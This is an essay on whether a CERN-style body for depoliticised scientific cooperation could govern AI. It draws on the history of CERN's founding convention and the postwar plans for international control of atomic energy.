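# Depoliticised scientific cooperation as a model for governing AI, and its limits when states compete

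## What does it mean to take cooperation on a technology out of politics?

Depoliticised scientific cooperation is an arrangement in which governments have scientists from many countries work on a shared problem and agree to keep political disputes out of the work. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. As artificial intelligence (AI) has become more capable, researchers and officials have asked whether the same arrangement would work for its dangers. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published an essay on whether a body modelled on CERN might let people work on AI's problems "in an environment of depoliticized cooperation". According to the essay, such a body could do useful safety research, but it might also be too expensive or unnecessary, and most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China,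 which are arguably in a new cold war.

Depoliticisation means moving a matter out of open dispute between governments by treating it as technical and handing it to experts. The idea has a longer history in the study of domestic economic policy. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) returns to the political scientist Peter Burnham, who in 2001 described a way of governing that places the political character of decisions "at one remove". Decisions placed at one remove are still political. When a government lets an independent central bank set interest rates, for example, the rates remain a political matter even though the government no longer sets them.

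Insulation is narrower and more tangible. It consists of the legal, financial and staffing rules that limit how far a government can direct an organisation's work. For example, a treaty can give a laboratory immunity from national courts, and staff rules can forbid employees to take instructions from their home governments. Such rules are harder to write when more is at stake, as with a contested technology. Control of a contested technology brings military or economic power, so states dispute who may have it and on what terms. Uranium enrichment is one such technology. The Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN found in 2012, is a particle rather than a technology, and it has no military use. AI is closer to uranium enrichment, since governments already restrict who may buy the chips that run it.

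### Laboratories, panels and agencies

International scientific organisations do different jobs, and people who want one for AI do not always say which job it should do. A joint laboratory is a research facility that several states own, fund and run together. CERN, for example, gives physicists machines that no single member could afford. A scientific assessment panel reviews existing research but does none of its own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate science and tells governments how firm the findings are. A technical agency is a body of experts that inspects or sets standards under a treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

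What a government gives up depends on the kind of body it joins. A government that joins a laboratory pays a subscription and sends scientists. One that takes part in an assessment panel has to put up with reports it may dislike. One that accepts an inspecting agency must open its own facilities to foreigners and risk being caught cheating. CERN is a laboratory and has never enforced standards, so its good record is weak evidence that states would tolerate inspectors. Yet some of the current demand is for a body with that sort of power. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) covered one such appeal in October 2026.

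### Three claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who offers CERN as a model for governing AI makes at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that rules can insulate an international scientific organisation from the governments that fund it. The second is that scientific cooperation can survive rivalry between those governments. The third, and by far the most ambitious, is that such cooperation can govern a dangerous technology, that is, affect who builds it and within what limits.

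CERN's beginnings show that insulating a laboratory from politics is different from governing a technology. In the spring of 1950, some physicists in France drew up a plan for a shared West European centre for atomic research, with both a particle accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Isidor Rabi, the American physicist who proposed a European laboratory at a United Nations meeting that June, gave American backing only to an accelerator, the historian John Krige recounts in *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*. Rabi explained in a later interview that nuclear energy had military and commercial associations and "would have been full of rivalry". So the founders made CERN easier to insulate by leaving out the technology that states were competing over. However well that insulation worked, CERN had no say over the reactors or warheads of any member state.

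### Merton's norms and the boycott of German science

Much of the hope that science can stand apart from politics rests on a view of how scientists behave. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of that view in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), at a time when Nazi ideologues were dividing physics into "Aryan" and "non-Aryan" kinds. He described four norms that scientists feel bound by and believe to be right as well as useful.

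The norm of universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal tests, regardless of the race, nationality or religion of the person making it. Merton's example was that no Nuremberg decree can invalidate the Haber process (a German method of making ammonia). Under the norm he called "communism", which is the direct opposite of secrecy, discoveries belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness means putting knowledge ahead of private advantage, and organised scepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is in. Scientific internationalism, the belief that science belongs to no nation and that scientists should cooperate across political divisions, follows fairly directly from universalism and communism.

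Scientists often depart from Merton's norms, and later critics described rival "counternorms", such as guarding one's results, that scientists also follow. Merton's norms are also difficult to apply to a contested technology, because universalism settles whether a finding is true but not who may use it, and the norm against secrecy is the first to be abandoned when a finding is worth money or has military value. Chatham House points out that commercial AI laboratories will want to keep their data and model designs to themselves.

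Merton knew that war strains the norms. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, among them Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto in support of their country, and scientists in Germany, France and Britain were soon accusing one another of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton replied that these accusations presuppose the norm, since anyone who did not think science should be free of national bias would see it as patriotism rather than a disgrace. That is a fair point about ideals, but it doesn't show whether an international body would hold together in a crisis.

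After the war, Allied scientists had not forgotten that the manifesto denied Germany's war guilt and war crimes and glorified German militarism. Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegations from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels and set up an International Research Council to control international scientific relations, with a union under it for each discipline. According to Fox (2019), in *The International Research Council and Its Unions*, the principle behind these bodies was that Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire should have no place in them, and that scientists from those countries should stay away from congresses. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language after World War I* reports that the new organisations also admitted only French and English as official languages.

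At first the boycott inflicted the humiliation its organisers intended. Many scientists in Germany and abroad protested, and some Germans responded with a counter-boycott, which slowed the return to normal. The exclusion ended in 1926, the year Germany joined the League of Nations. How it ended is awkward for scientific internationalism, because on Krige's account the national academies gave up their "patriotic agitation" only under pressure from their own governments, which by then wanted better relations with Germany. Meanwhile, German went into a lasting decline as a language of science.

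After 1945, nobody organised a comparable exclusion of German scientists, although the crimes were far worse. Krige attributes this partly to the pitiful state of European science compared with American science, and partly to the communist threat and the pressure for European integration. Individual scientists still felt anger and contempt towards German colleagues, but mostly kept it to themselves. Welcoming German scientists back was therefore as political as excluding them after the First World War had been.

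### Functionalism: binding states together one task at a time

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, set out the theory known as functionalism in *A Working Peace System* in 1943. It starts from needs that states share and cannot meet alone, and it does not require scientists to be above politics. Governments give one such task, say shipping or disease control, to an international agency whose reach is set by the task rather than by national borders. The agency's specialists do the job. People come to rely on the result, so governments find it easier to hand over a second task and then a third. No state has to surrender its sovereignty all at once, but over the years the agencies do so much of the work of government that a war between their members would wreck services everyone depends on. Mitrany envisaged the agencies eventually replacing the system of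 states altogether.

Mitrany drew on the ideas of Arthur Salter for his theory. Salter was a British official who had worked on pooling Allied shipping in the First World War and then in the technical branches of the League of Nations. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the planners of the United Nations took the theory into account, above all when they set up the UN's specialised agencies.

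Critics have offered reasons why those agencies have not supplanted the states. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French rereading of Mitrany, argues that he put too much faith in reason and common needs, and ended up implying that experts could resolve political conflicts by debating them. *International functionalism and democracy* (Theiler, 2022) observes that Mitrany made no provision for democracy inside the agencies, although they would face political conflict too. An agency that runs shipping, for example, has to decide whose cargo waits, and those people will want to know who gave it the right to decide. Functionalism also assumes that a state will be content with its own benefits even if a rival benefits more (the problem of relative gains), which is a large assumption for a contested technology.

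### Epistemic communities: experts who shape what states want

Mitrany assumed that states already know what they need. Fifty years later the political scientist Peter Haas began from the opposite case. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, argued that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often cannot tell where their country's interest lies. A thinning ozone layer is one of the examples. The officials turn for advice to what Haas called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members have four things in common:

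- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- tests for what counts as valid knowledge
- a policy project, meaning practices they direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off

The experts then tell officials what the national interest is, or explain the problem so that officials can work it out. A government they persuade goes on to influence others. If members of the network also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of how those institutions routinely work, and cooperation may continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted. In this theory, governments stay in charge but come to see their interests differently, which makes it more modest than Mitrany's and more plausible.

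Haas acknowledged that how far states follow the experts "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power". One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political contention. That is a serious restriction, since it suggests that expertise counts most where there is already little political conflict. Nuclear arms control is a partial counterexample. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a community of American specialists with a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally. But Adler also found that the community was a collection of factions with some common ground, and that political selection determined which of their ideas took hold.

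AI already has something that resembles an epistemic community. In 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Huawei, Alibaba and Tsinghua University, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). They argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn, except sensitive intellectual property, serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They call the document a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they concede that better methods will not be enough without standards, incentives and accountability, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The policy project is the weakest of the four things on Haas's list here, which may be why people from rival countries could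 put their names to the document.

### Who decides that a matter is technical?

Lucile Maertens and Marieke Louis, political scientists who have spent years observing international organisations, consider the claim to be merely technical a political act. In an interview in *Why International Organisations Hate Politics* (Rinaldi, 2022), they distinguish "apolitical" from "depoliticised", which people often confuse. An apolitical matter has no political character to begin with, while a depoliticised matter had one that somebody has played down, concealed or removed.

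Their example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries. Its creators had a political aim: they wanted to challenge the measurement of development by national income alone. But the index combines three variables into one number, and a reader who sees only that number does not see that somebody chose the variables and their weights. Maertens describes a subtler case, in which states disagreed about what UN peacekeepers should do to protect the environment, partly because the answer affected what equipment they would have to buy. UN bodies produced an online training course on the subject, which left the disagreement unresolved but passed responsibility for applying the advice to the peacekeepers who took the course.

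Depoliticisation can still help rivals cooperate. Louis notes that international organisations take a neutral position to win the confidence of both sides in a dispute, and rivals who will not negotiate may still send scientists to a meeting. But depoliticisation also leaves choices unexamined. In the Singapore priorities, for example, Bengio and colleagues list as research tasks under biological and chemical security both measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker and defining practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk. Researchers can measure the help, but someone has to decide how much is too much and which country's companies should bear the cost of stopping there. If governments leave those decisions to a panel of experts, they will still argue over who sits on it.

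## How was CERN shielded from politics, and whose politics created it?

CERN's insulation from politics rests on a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which twelve European states signed in Paris and which entered into force on 29 September 1954. It has twenty articles and a financial protocol, and the version now in force dates from 1971. Each of its main clauses blocks one way governments could use the laboratory for their own purposes, but most leave another open.

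### What the convention blocks, clause by clause

Article II of CERN's founding convention limits it to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and says it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must also publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A defence ministry therefore cannot commission work from CERN or classify what its physicists find. The 1953 text also specified the two accelerators CERN was to build (machines that drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study the collisions).

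The duty to publish probably protects CERN more than the ban on military work does. Weapons research needs secrecy, so a laboratory that has to publish is a poor place for it, and outsiders can check whether it publishes. Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, finds this reasoning among the Swiss delegates who helped negotiate CERN's terms and wanted the laboratory to be open to scrutiny. One of them, the Geneva politician Albert Picot, wanted the talks to stay under UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, because it was "a glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets.

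Article II does not restrict how governments use the published results, or what physicists do for their governments outside their CERN research. Murray Gell-Mann, an American theorist and Nobel laureate, advised the US government on bombing strategies in Vietnam while doing research at CERN, according to Hof, Ienna and Turchetti in *The Protest that Never Was*.

Under Article III, a new state can join only if every existing member agrees. This prevents a group of members from bringing in a country that another member fears, but it also lets any one government keep a country out for purely political reasons. The same article asks members to help people and information move between them, though each state keeps its own immigration laws. CERN itself has to publish, but no member has to hand over information if it considers that doing so would harm its security. That exception has mattered little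 in particle physics. In a contested technology, governments would probably withhold the information that other members most wanted.

Article V gives each state one vote in the Council, CERN's governing body. Each government appoints two delegates to the Council (Wells, 2024, *Governance of CERN and LHC collaborations, Open Science*). Most decisions need a simple majority, but new programmes need two-thirds of all the members, and budgets need two-thirds of those voting.

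The rule for budgets used to be looser. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), the British government's printing of the original text, requires no special majority for the budget. Under its first scale of contributions, Britain and France were to pay 23.84% each and West Germany 17.70%, so three states supplied about 65% of the money but had three of the twelve votes. The seven smallest contributors together paid less than a fifth, and on paper they could have passed a budget against everyone else. The two-thirds rule makes that harder, but each state still has one vote, whatever it contributes. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote. These rules keep a rich member from buying control, but governments still decide CERN's scientific policy through the Council, which is made up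 of their delegates.

Article VI protects the staff, who "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government". Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. These rules prohibit direct orders but do not keep politics out of hiring, which the Council ultimately controls. When CERN filled its first senior posts in 1954, none of the division leaders was German, although West Germany was the third-largest contributor. Officials told the physicist Werner Heisenberg that the German candidates had not been good enough. He did not believe them, and Krige gives a reason to think he was right. Felix Bloch, the first Director-General, told a German colleague that he could hardly support a German for head of administration and finance unless he was sure that the candidate had "no compromising political past".

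Article VI also covers fewer people than one might expect. CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff and a far larger community of researchers who still belong to institutes at home, according to *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026), the Geneva foundation GESDA's account of a visit to the laboratory. These researchers come under the Director-General's authority while they work at CERN, but their employers and the governments behind them can call the researchers back.

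Article VII ties each state's contribution to its national income, on a scale that the Council revises every three years, so members do not have to argue over their shares every year. The 1953 text also capped any one state's share of the basic programme at 25%, so that CERN would never depend on a single state for its funding. Since 1971 the Council has been able to set a cap for each programme. The formula could not force governments to pay, however. CERN's *Member states* records that Spain received reductions of 50%, 35% and 20% in three successive years from 1964, then asked for another, which the finance committee refused. Spain left at the end of 1968 and rejoined in 1983.

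Article IX covers CERN's legal position in surprisingly little detail. It gives CERN legal personality in the member states but leaves privileges and immunities, "if any", to separate agreements. The one with Switzerland, which took two years to negotiate, mattered most. CERN's archive is inviolable, nobody may censor its official communications, and the Swiss authorities can act against staff only with the Director-General's authorisation. In 1971, after a worker suffocated in a storage tank, a Swiss magistrate called CERN employees as witnesses, and the director of administration replied that none of them should testify without the Director-General's permission. CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004) describes a later protocol that brought similar status in the other member states. CERN is also exempt from the European Union's data protection law.

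Immunity protects CERN from the host's police and courts, but CERN still depends on the host's goodwill, and its managers restricted their staff's political activity to keep it. The staff regulations of 1955 told employees to refrain from any public political declaration incompatible with their duties to CERN, and political activity needed the Director-General's approval. In 1964, 900 CERN workers signed a petition for the release of political prisoners in South Africa. The managers forbade its promoter, the physicist Michael Pentz, to publicise it, and one of them explained that it called into question Switzerland's "friendly relations" with the South Africans. The Director-General, Victor Weisskopf, also vetoed a television interview, because CERN "must remain neutral". Hof and colleagues point out that this suited the Swiss government's policy and so was not neutral. The managers depoliticised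 the issue in Maertens and Louis's sense, because they hid the political disagreement without resolving it.

### Is CERN safer than a national laboratory?

Many people credit these rules with giving CERN a protection that national laboratories lack. Höne and Kurbalija (2018), in *Accelerating Basic Science in an Intergovernmental Framework*, regard its governance as a blueprint for promoting scientific goals "beyond narrow political considerations". Hal Salzman, in CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world*, attributes this protection to the ban on military work and to letting scientists make most project decisions. During the GESDA visit, the CERN physicist Pippa Wells said the first of three reasons for the laboratory's long life was its convention, which commits states for longer than any one government lasts.

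CERN's Convention supports part of this. One government can cut a national laboratory's budget, replace its head or turn it over to weapons work. For CERN to do military research, Article II would have to be changed, and every member would have to accept the change in writing. Dismissing the Director-General takes two-thirds of all the members, as does expelling a state, which is possible only if the state has failed to meet its obligations. CERN is therefore much better protected against any single member than a national laboratory is against its own government. Congress's cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American accelerator, in 1993 fits this view. Krige recalls in Physics Today (2004) that many physicists then saw the future of their field in a world laboratory modelled on CERN. But one cancelled machine is weak evidence, and Salzman himself called for a systematic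 examination of how CERN's governance works.

The treaty gives less support to Wells's point about long commitments. Since the first seven years ran out in 1961, any member has been free to leave. A state that gives notice today leaves at the end of the next financial year, which is sooner than many governments face re-election. The treaty discourages leaving in one respect, because only the remaining members would share CERN's assets if it ever closed. But Wells's other two reasons, the accumulated machines and the people committed to them, probably explain more about why members stay. Austria threatened to leave in 2009 but changed its mind after an international outcry.

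Salzman's point about scientists describes custom more than law. The convention leaves the choice of programmes to the Council. The convention has required a Scientific Policy Committee only since 1971, and it gives that committee no powers of its own. In practice, physicists across Europe draw up a strategy every six or seven years, and the Council usually has good reason to follow it because the delegates have no rival plan for particle physics. If governments did have their own plans, the same voting rules would let them impose those plans. The Council can also act politically as a body, as it did when it ended CERN's cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

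### Rabi's resolution and American foreign policy

The governments that set up CERN had political motives, and Krige's archival work shows how far the United States shared and encouraged them. Rabi spoke in Florence in June 1950 as a member of the American delegation to UNESCO. The State Department had authorised his resolution, and he had consulted several European physicists. The resolution was vague, asking UNESCO to encourage regional research centres in "fields where the effort of any one country is insufficient for the task". It did not name a physics centre, according to the New York Times report reproduced in Today in Science History's *Prof. Rabi of U. S. at Unesco Parley Asks Setting Up*. Rabi himself specified Western Europe as the region and accelerators as the first priority.

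European physicists welcomed Rabi's speech mainly as a sign that the United States would not obstruct them. In 1950 people still associated physics with reactors, bombs and state secrets, and the United States limited what its scientists could share even with allies. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, had made much of that secrecy pointless. Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island that nine American universities shared, and he liked to say that CERN was the same thing with governments instead of universities. But Brookhaven was getting a reactor as well as an accelerator, and many Europeans at first thought Rabi was proposing both.

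Besides his fear of rivalry, Rabi had another reason to favour a laboratory without a reactor: it would allow West Germany to take part. He had named West Germany as a possible member before it had even joined UNESCO. The Allies' occupation law of April 1946 forbade Germans to do applied nuclear physics or build reactors, so a European laboratory with a reactor would have had to exclude them. Even accelerators had been sensitive. German physicists could not restart their only cyclotron until 1947, and in 1948 the American military government refused a request from Göttingen for a modest new machine. A joint laboratory with only accelerators would let West German physics recover within an intergovernmental body that did no military work and where neighbouring countries could watch. The choice of equipment therefore depended partly on which countries were meant to join.

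American policy in Europe generally also aimed to revive Germany by binding it to its neighbours. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme announced in 1947, was meant to rebuild Western Europe as a barrier to communism, and American officials thought the plan would fail without German industry. France feared a strong Germany, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in May 1950 to put coal and steel production under supranational control. Rabi made his speech a month later. The British delegation in Florence suggested paying for the laboratory with Marshall funds. On his way home, Rabi asked for the money at the responsible office in Paris but did not get it.

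The United States also expected some scientific benefit. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all grown out of foreign discoveries. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. Having Europeans do the unclassified basic research in the meantime was convenient for the United States.

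Krige suggests that CERN was useful for gathering informal intelligence. In May 1950 a State Department panel under Lloyd Berkner, with Rabi among its members, reported that international exchange allowed American scientists to gauge discreetly what their colleagues in the Soviet Union and elsewhere could do. A laboratory where Europe's best physicists talked freely about their latest work would serve that purpose well. The openness that kept weapons work out of CERN also let every visitor see how good the others were. But the panel was writing about scientific exchange in general, before CERN existed, so its report is evidence of what officials hoped for, not of what happened in Geneva.

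Communists in Western Europe suspected at the time that CERN would serve American interests and do military research. A 1953 pamphlet denounced the laboratory as an American plan to take over science, and Geneva's communist party forced a referendum against it but lost. The communists were wrong about military research but closer to the truth about American interests.

### The European account, and Krige's reply to his critics

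Europeans had their own plans before Rabi spoke. In December 1949 the French science administrator Raoul Dautry persuaded a European cultural conference in Lausanne to call for a study of a European centre for atomic research. After the Florence meeting, the French physicist Pierre Auger and his group designed a project and scaled it down to win over sceptics such as Paul Scherrer, the leading physicist in Switzerland. Governments debated the scaled-down project in 1951, and the members then paid for it.

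In a letter in Physics Today's *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005), Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, argued that Krige had given the Americans too much weight and that Rabi had essentially summed up two earlier initiatives. One came from physicists including Auger and the Italian Edoardo Amaldi, who saw that European countries could compete in nuclear physics only together. The other came from the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who had promoted the Lausanne conference and considered himself one of CERN's founding fathers. Schopper quoted Rabi as saying that he "bowed out" once UNESCO had adopted the resolution, because CERN was to be a European affair. He also cited the atomic bomb as a motive for Rabi, who regarded CERN as a peaceful compensation for it and said at the laboratory's thirtieth anniversary that the bomb's success had helped to make CERN possible. In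 another letter, Sameen Ahmed Khan made a case for Amaldi's role.

Krige (2005) replied in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that his point was Rabi's foreign policy agenda in Florence, which was to keep the reactor out and bring West Germany in. He was not trying to assign credit among the founders, whose roles he and three colleagues had already discussed at length in a history of CERN.

The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Schopper is right that Europeans had the idea first and did nearly all the work. Krige is right that American policy helped to determine what kind of laboratory they could have, and nothing in Schopper's letter contradicts that. It is harder to say whether the Europeans would have given up the reactor anyway. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, reports that the scientists knew nuclear energy was too sensitive for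 governments to share. If so, Rabi was urging a choice they were already partly inclined to make. In a review of Krige's book *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, the historian Michael Gordin (2007) finds the argument compelling and describes American power as something that Europeans negotiated rather than passively accepted or actively resisted.

On either account, the reactor had been dropped from the plans before the founders wrote any rules to protect the rest from politics. Governments could easily agree to Article II's ban on military work because nobody expected a large accelerator to be of much military use. CERN is therefore good evidence that rules can protect a shared laboratory when governments do not urgently need to control its science, but poor evidence about what the same rules could do for a science that governments urgently need to control.

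### Yugoslavia, the neutrals and the unanimity rule

CERN's *Bring nations together* says that the laboratory has always been open to scientists of all nations, "overcoming political barriers". This is broadly true of visiting scientists, and CERN dealt early on with the Soviet bloc's joint laboratory at Dubna, but it is not true of membership. Eight of the twelve founders belonged to NATO when they signed the convention, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. The other three, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, were together to pay just under 11% of the first budgets.

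Switzerland had more influence than its share of 3.71% would suggest, because it was the likely host. Under the policy of its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, Switzerland as a neutral state should avoid political organisations but could join "technical" ones. It stayed out of the United Nations, for example, but belonged to UNESCO. Petitpierre's department insisted that CERN do no secret work and be open to every European country, including those in the East, so that it would count as technical.

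The larger states wanted to keep Eastern Europe out. French and Italian delegates said in the corridors that they wanted only Western European members, since the East would gain valuable information and give nothing in return. Britain also wanted to let in the Commonwealth and the United States, and had the word "European" struck from the description of possible members. Only Switzerland voted against the change. Petitpierre, the Swiss foreign minister, feared "a new organization of the Western bloc" and was ready to give up hosting the laboratory.

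The unanimity rule in Article III let members exclude Eastern countries without compromising Swiss neutrality. Neutrality required only that those countries be free to apply, not that they be admitted, so any state could ask to join and any member could refuse it. Krige, quoted by Strasser, concludes that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". The membership record supports him. Poland became an observer in 1964, the only Eastern European country to do so, and no member of the Soviet bloc joined until Poland did in 1991, after the bloc had collapsed.

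The neutral countries were also less detached than the word "neutral" implies. In 1951 Switzerland reluctantly signed an agreement with the United States that severely limited its exports to Eastern Europe. It also had its own atomic bomb programme. The Swiss government objected to military research only when it involved other countries, because that would have breached its neutrality. Still, the neutral countries did press for openness, and Strasser gives them much of the credit for keeping CERN free of military influence.

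Yugoslavia was a founding member of CERN and the only communist country to join before the Cold War ended. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, had fallen out with Stalin and was looking for closer ties with the West, and Shells and Pebbles explains Yugoslavia's membership by that quarrel. Yugoslavia gave notice on 29 September 1961 because it was struggling to pay. This was its first opportunity to do so, seven years to the day after the convention came into force. Ideology does not seem to have been the reason, since a year earlier Yugoslavia had agreed to admit Spain, then under Franco's dictatorship. That is slight evidence that CERN was insulated from politics, but Yugoslavia was to pay less than 2% of the budget and was nobody's rival in physics. We can therefore infer very little from its membership about whether the United States and the Soviet Union could have shared such a laboratory.

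### What happened when CERN turned to fusion

In 1958 CERN's managers considered moving into controlled fusion, a field with more at stake. Fusion promises energy from the process that powers the sun, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret alongside their thermonuclear weapons. That year the three governments released part of this research. CERN had physicists with relevant skills, and its managers worried about losing good engineers once their big accelerator was finished. They proposed a joint study group with Euratom, the new nuclear agency of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archival records to reconstruct what followed.

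The scientific advisers were uneasy from the start. Heisenberg warned of the cost, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett said that fusion went beyond CERN's remit and could lead to disputes over patents. Amaldi won them over by suggesting that the group leave out practical applications. But in June 1958 the Council members from outside Euratom blocked the plan. France and Italy, which were behind in fusion, wanted close collaboration. Britain, which was ahead and had tested a thermonuclear bomb the year before, wanted only an informal survey. The Swiss, the Greeks and the Scandinavians would accept the group only if it did not commit them to anything.

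The group met, with delegates from the US Atomic Energy Commission among those attending, and its members exchanged reports and coordinated projects to avoid duplication. No joint programme or laboratory followed. National rivalry was one cause, but the fusion results presented that September were also disappointing, and CERN had a strong case for sticking to accelerators. Still, the states that disagreed were allies or friendly neutrals that had cooperated successfully at CERN for four years, and the convention's rules had not changed. Britain later built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. Its first director was John Adams, who had led the fusion initiative at CERN.

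## Could scientific organisation control nuclear weapons?

Four years before Rabi backed a European laboratory without a reactor, a group of American consultants proposed an international organisation that would own the dangerous parts of nuclear technology and know more about them than any government. Governments never created it, but in 1958 scientists from East and West agreed on something much smaller, a plan for detecting nuclear tests. Within five months, new data undermined their figures.

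### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what safeguards the United States would need if nations put atomic energy under international control. The committee passed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Three others came from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He taught the others the physics and led the drafting, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In March 1946 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the consultants' scheme, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal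 plan.

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a system in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Peaceful and military work are the same for most of the way from the mine to the bomb, so an inspector at a reactor would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that able people would take such work, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. An agency that did nothing but police would also fall behind the science, and would then fail to recognise a new kind of factory.

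But their main objection was political. If every nation ran its own nuclear industry, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first. The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate all the plants that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. It would license nations and companies to do the work the consultants considered safe, such as using medical tracers and running small research reactors and, in time, some power stations.

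This arrangement was supposed to make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the uranium is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of the remaining inspection while surveying for ore and advising the operators of licensed reactors. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to arrange access.

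The Authority had to do leading research for the same reason. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to be "at least as inventive" as anyone trying to evade it, and they expected good scientists to join an organisation that was developing a new field. The Authority would have been both a joint laboratory and a technical agency.

Legal immunity of the kind CERN later received would not have protected the Authority's plants from seizure, and the consultants thought even a UN guard could be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. This was probably the most realistic part of the plan, because the consultants accepted that the rules might fail and considered where that would leave each country. But it also meant building plants that could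 make bomb material in countries that had none.

The weakest part of the plan was a technical one, "denaturing", which the consultants relied on so that power stations could stay in national hands. It meant mixing uranium or plutonium with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a state could reverse the process, and estimated that it would need two or three years to turn one reactor's fuel into a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing does not work as the planners hoped, and that the planners could plausibly have known this at the time. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The experts had used denaturing to separate safe work from dangerous work, and they were wrong about it even though it was within their own field.

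Barnard and colleagues also left open the hardest political question, which was the order in which the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give up its advantages. They held that this order might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left it to the negotiators. Their plan did not even require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. This was a reasonable way to divide the labour, but the two governments went on to quarrel mainly about the order.

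### What Baruch changed and what the Soviet Union offered

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, so he changed it. In his speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, he kept the Authority and its research but added punishment for violations (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so penalties had to be swift and certain, and no state could be allowed to block them. Because the UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto enforcement in the Security Council, Baruch wanted to abolish that veto where atomic energy was concerned.

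Historians disagree about how much else Baruch changed. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Energy Department, his only major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately not mentioned to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he also weakened the Authority and gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. They count an early survey of uranium deposits among the harsher features of his plan, since it would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. But Barnard and colleagues had already wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials because everything else depended on them. Their reason was technically sound, but starting there still required a large concession from the Soviet Union.

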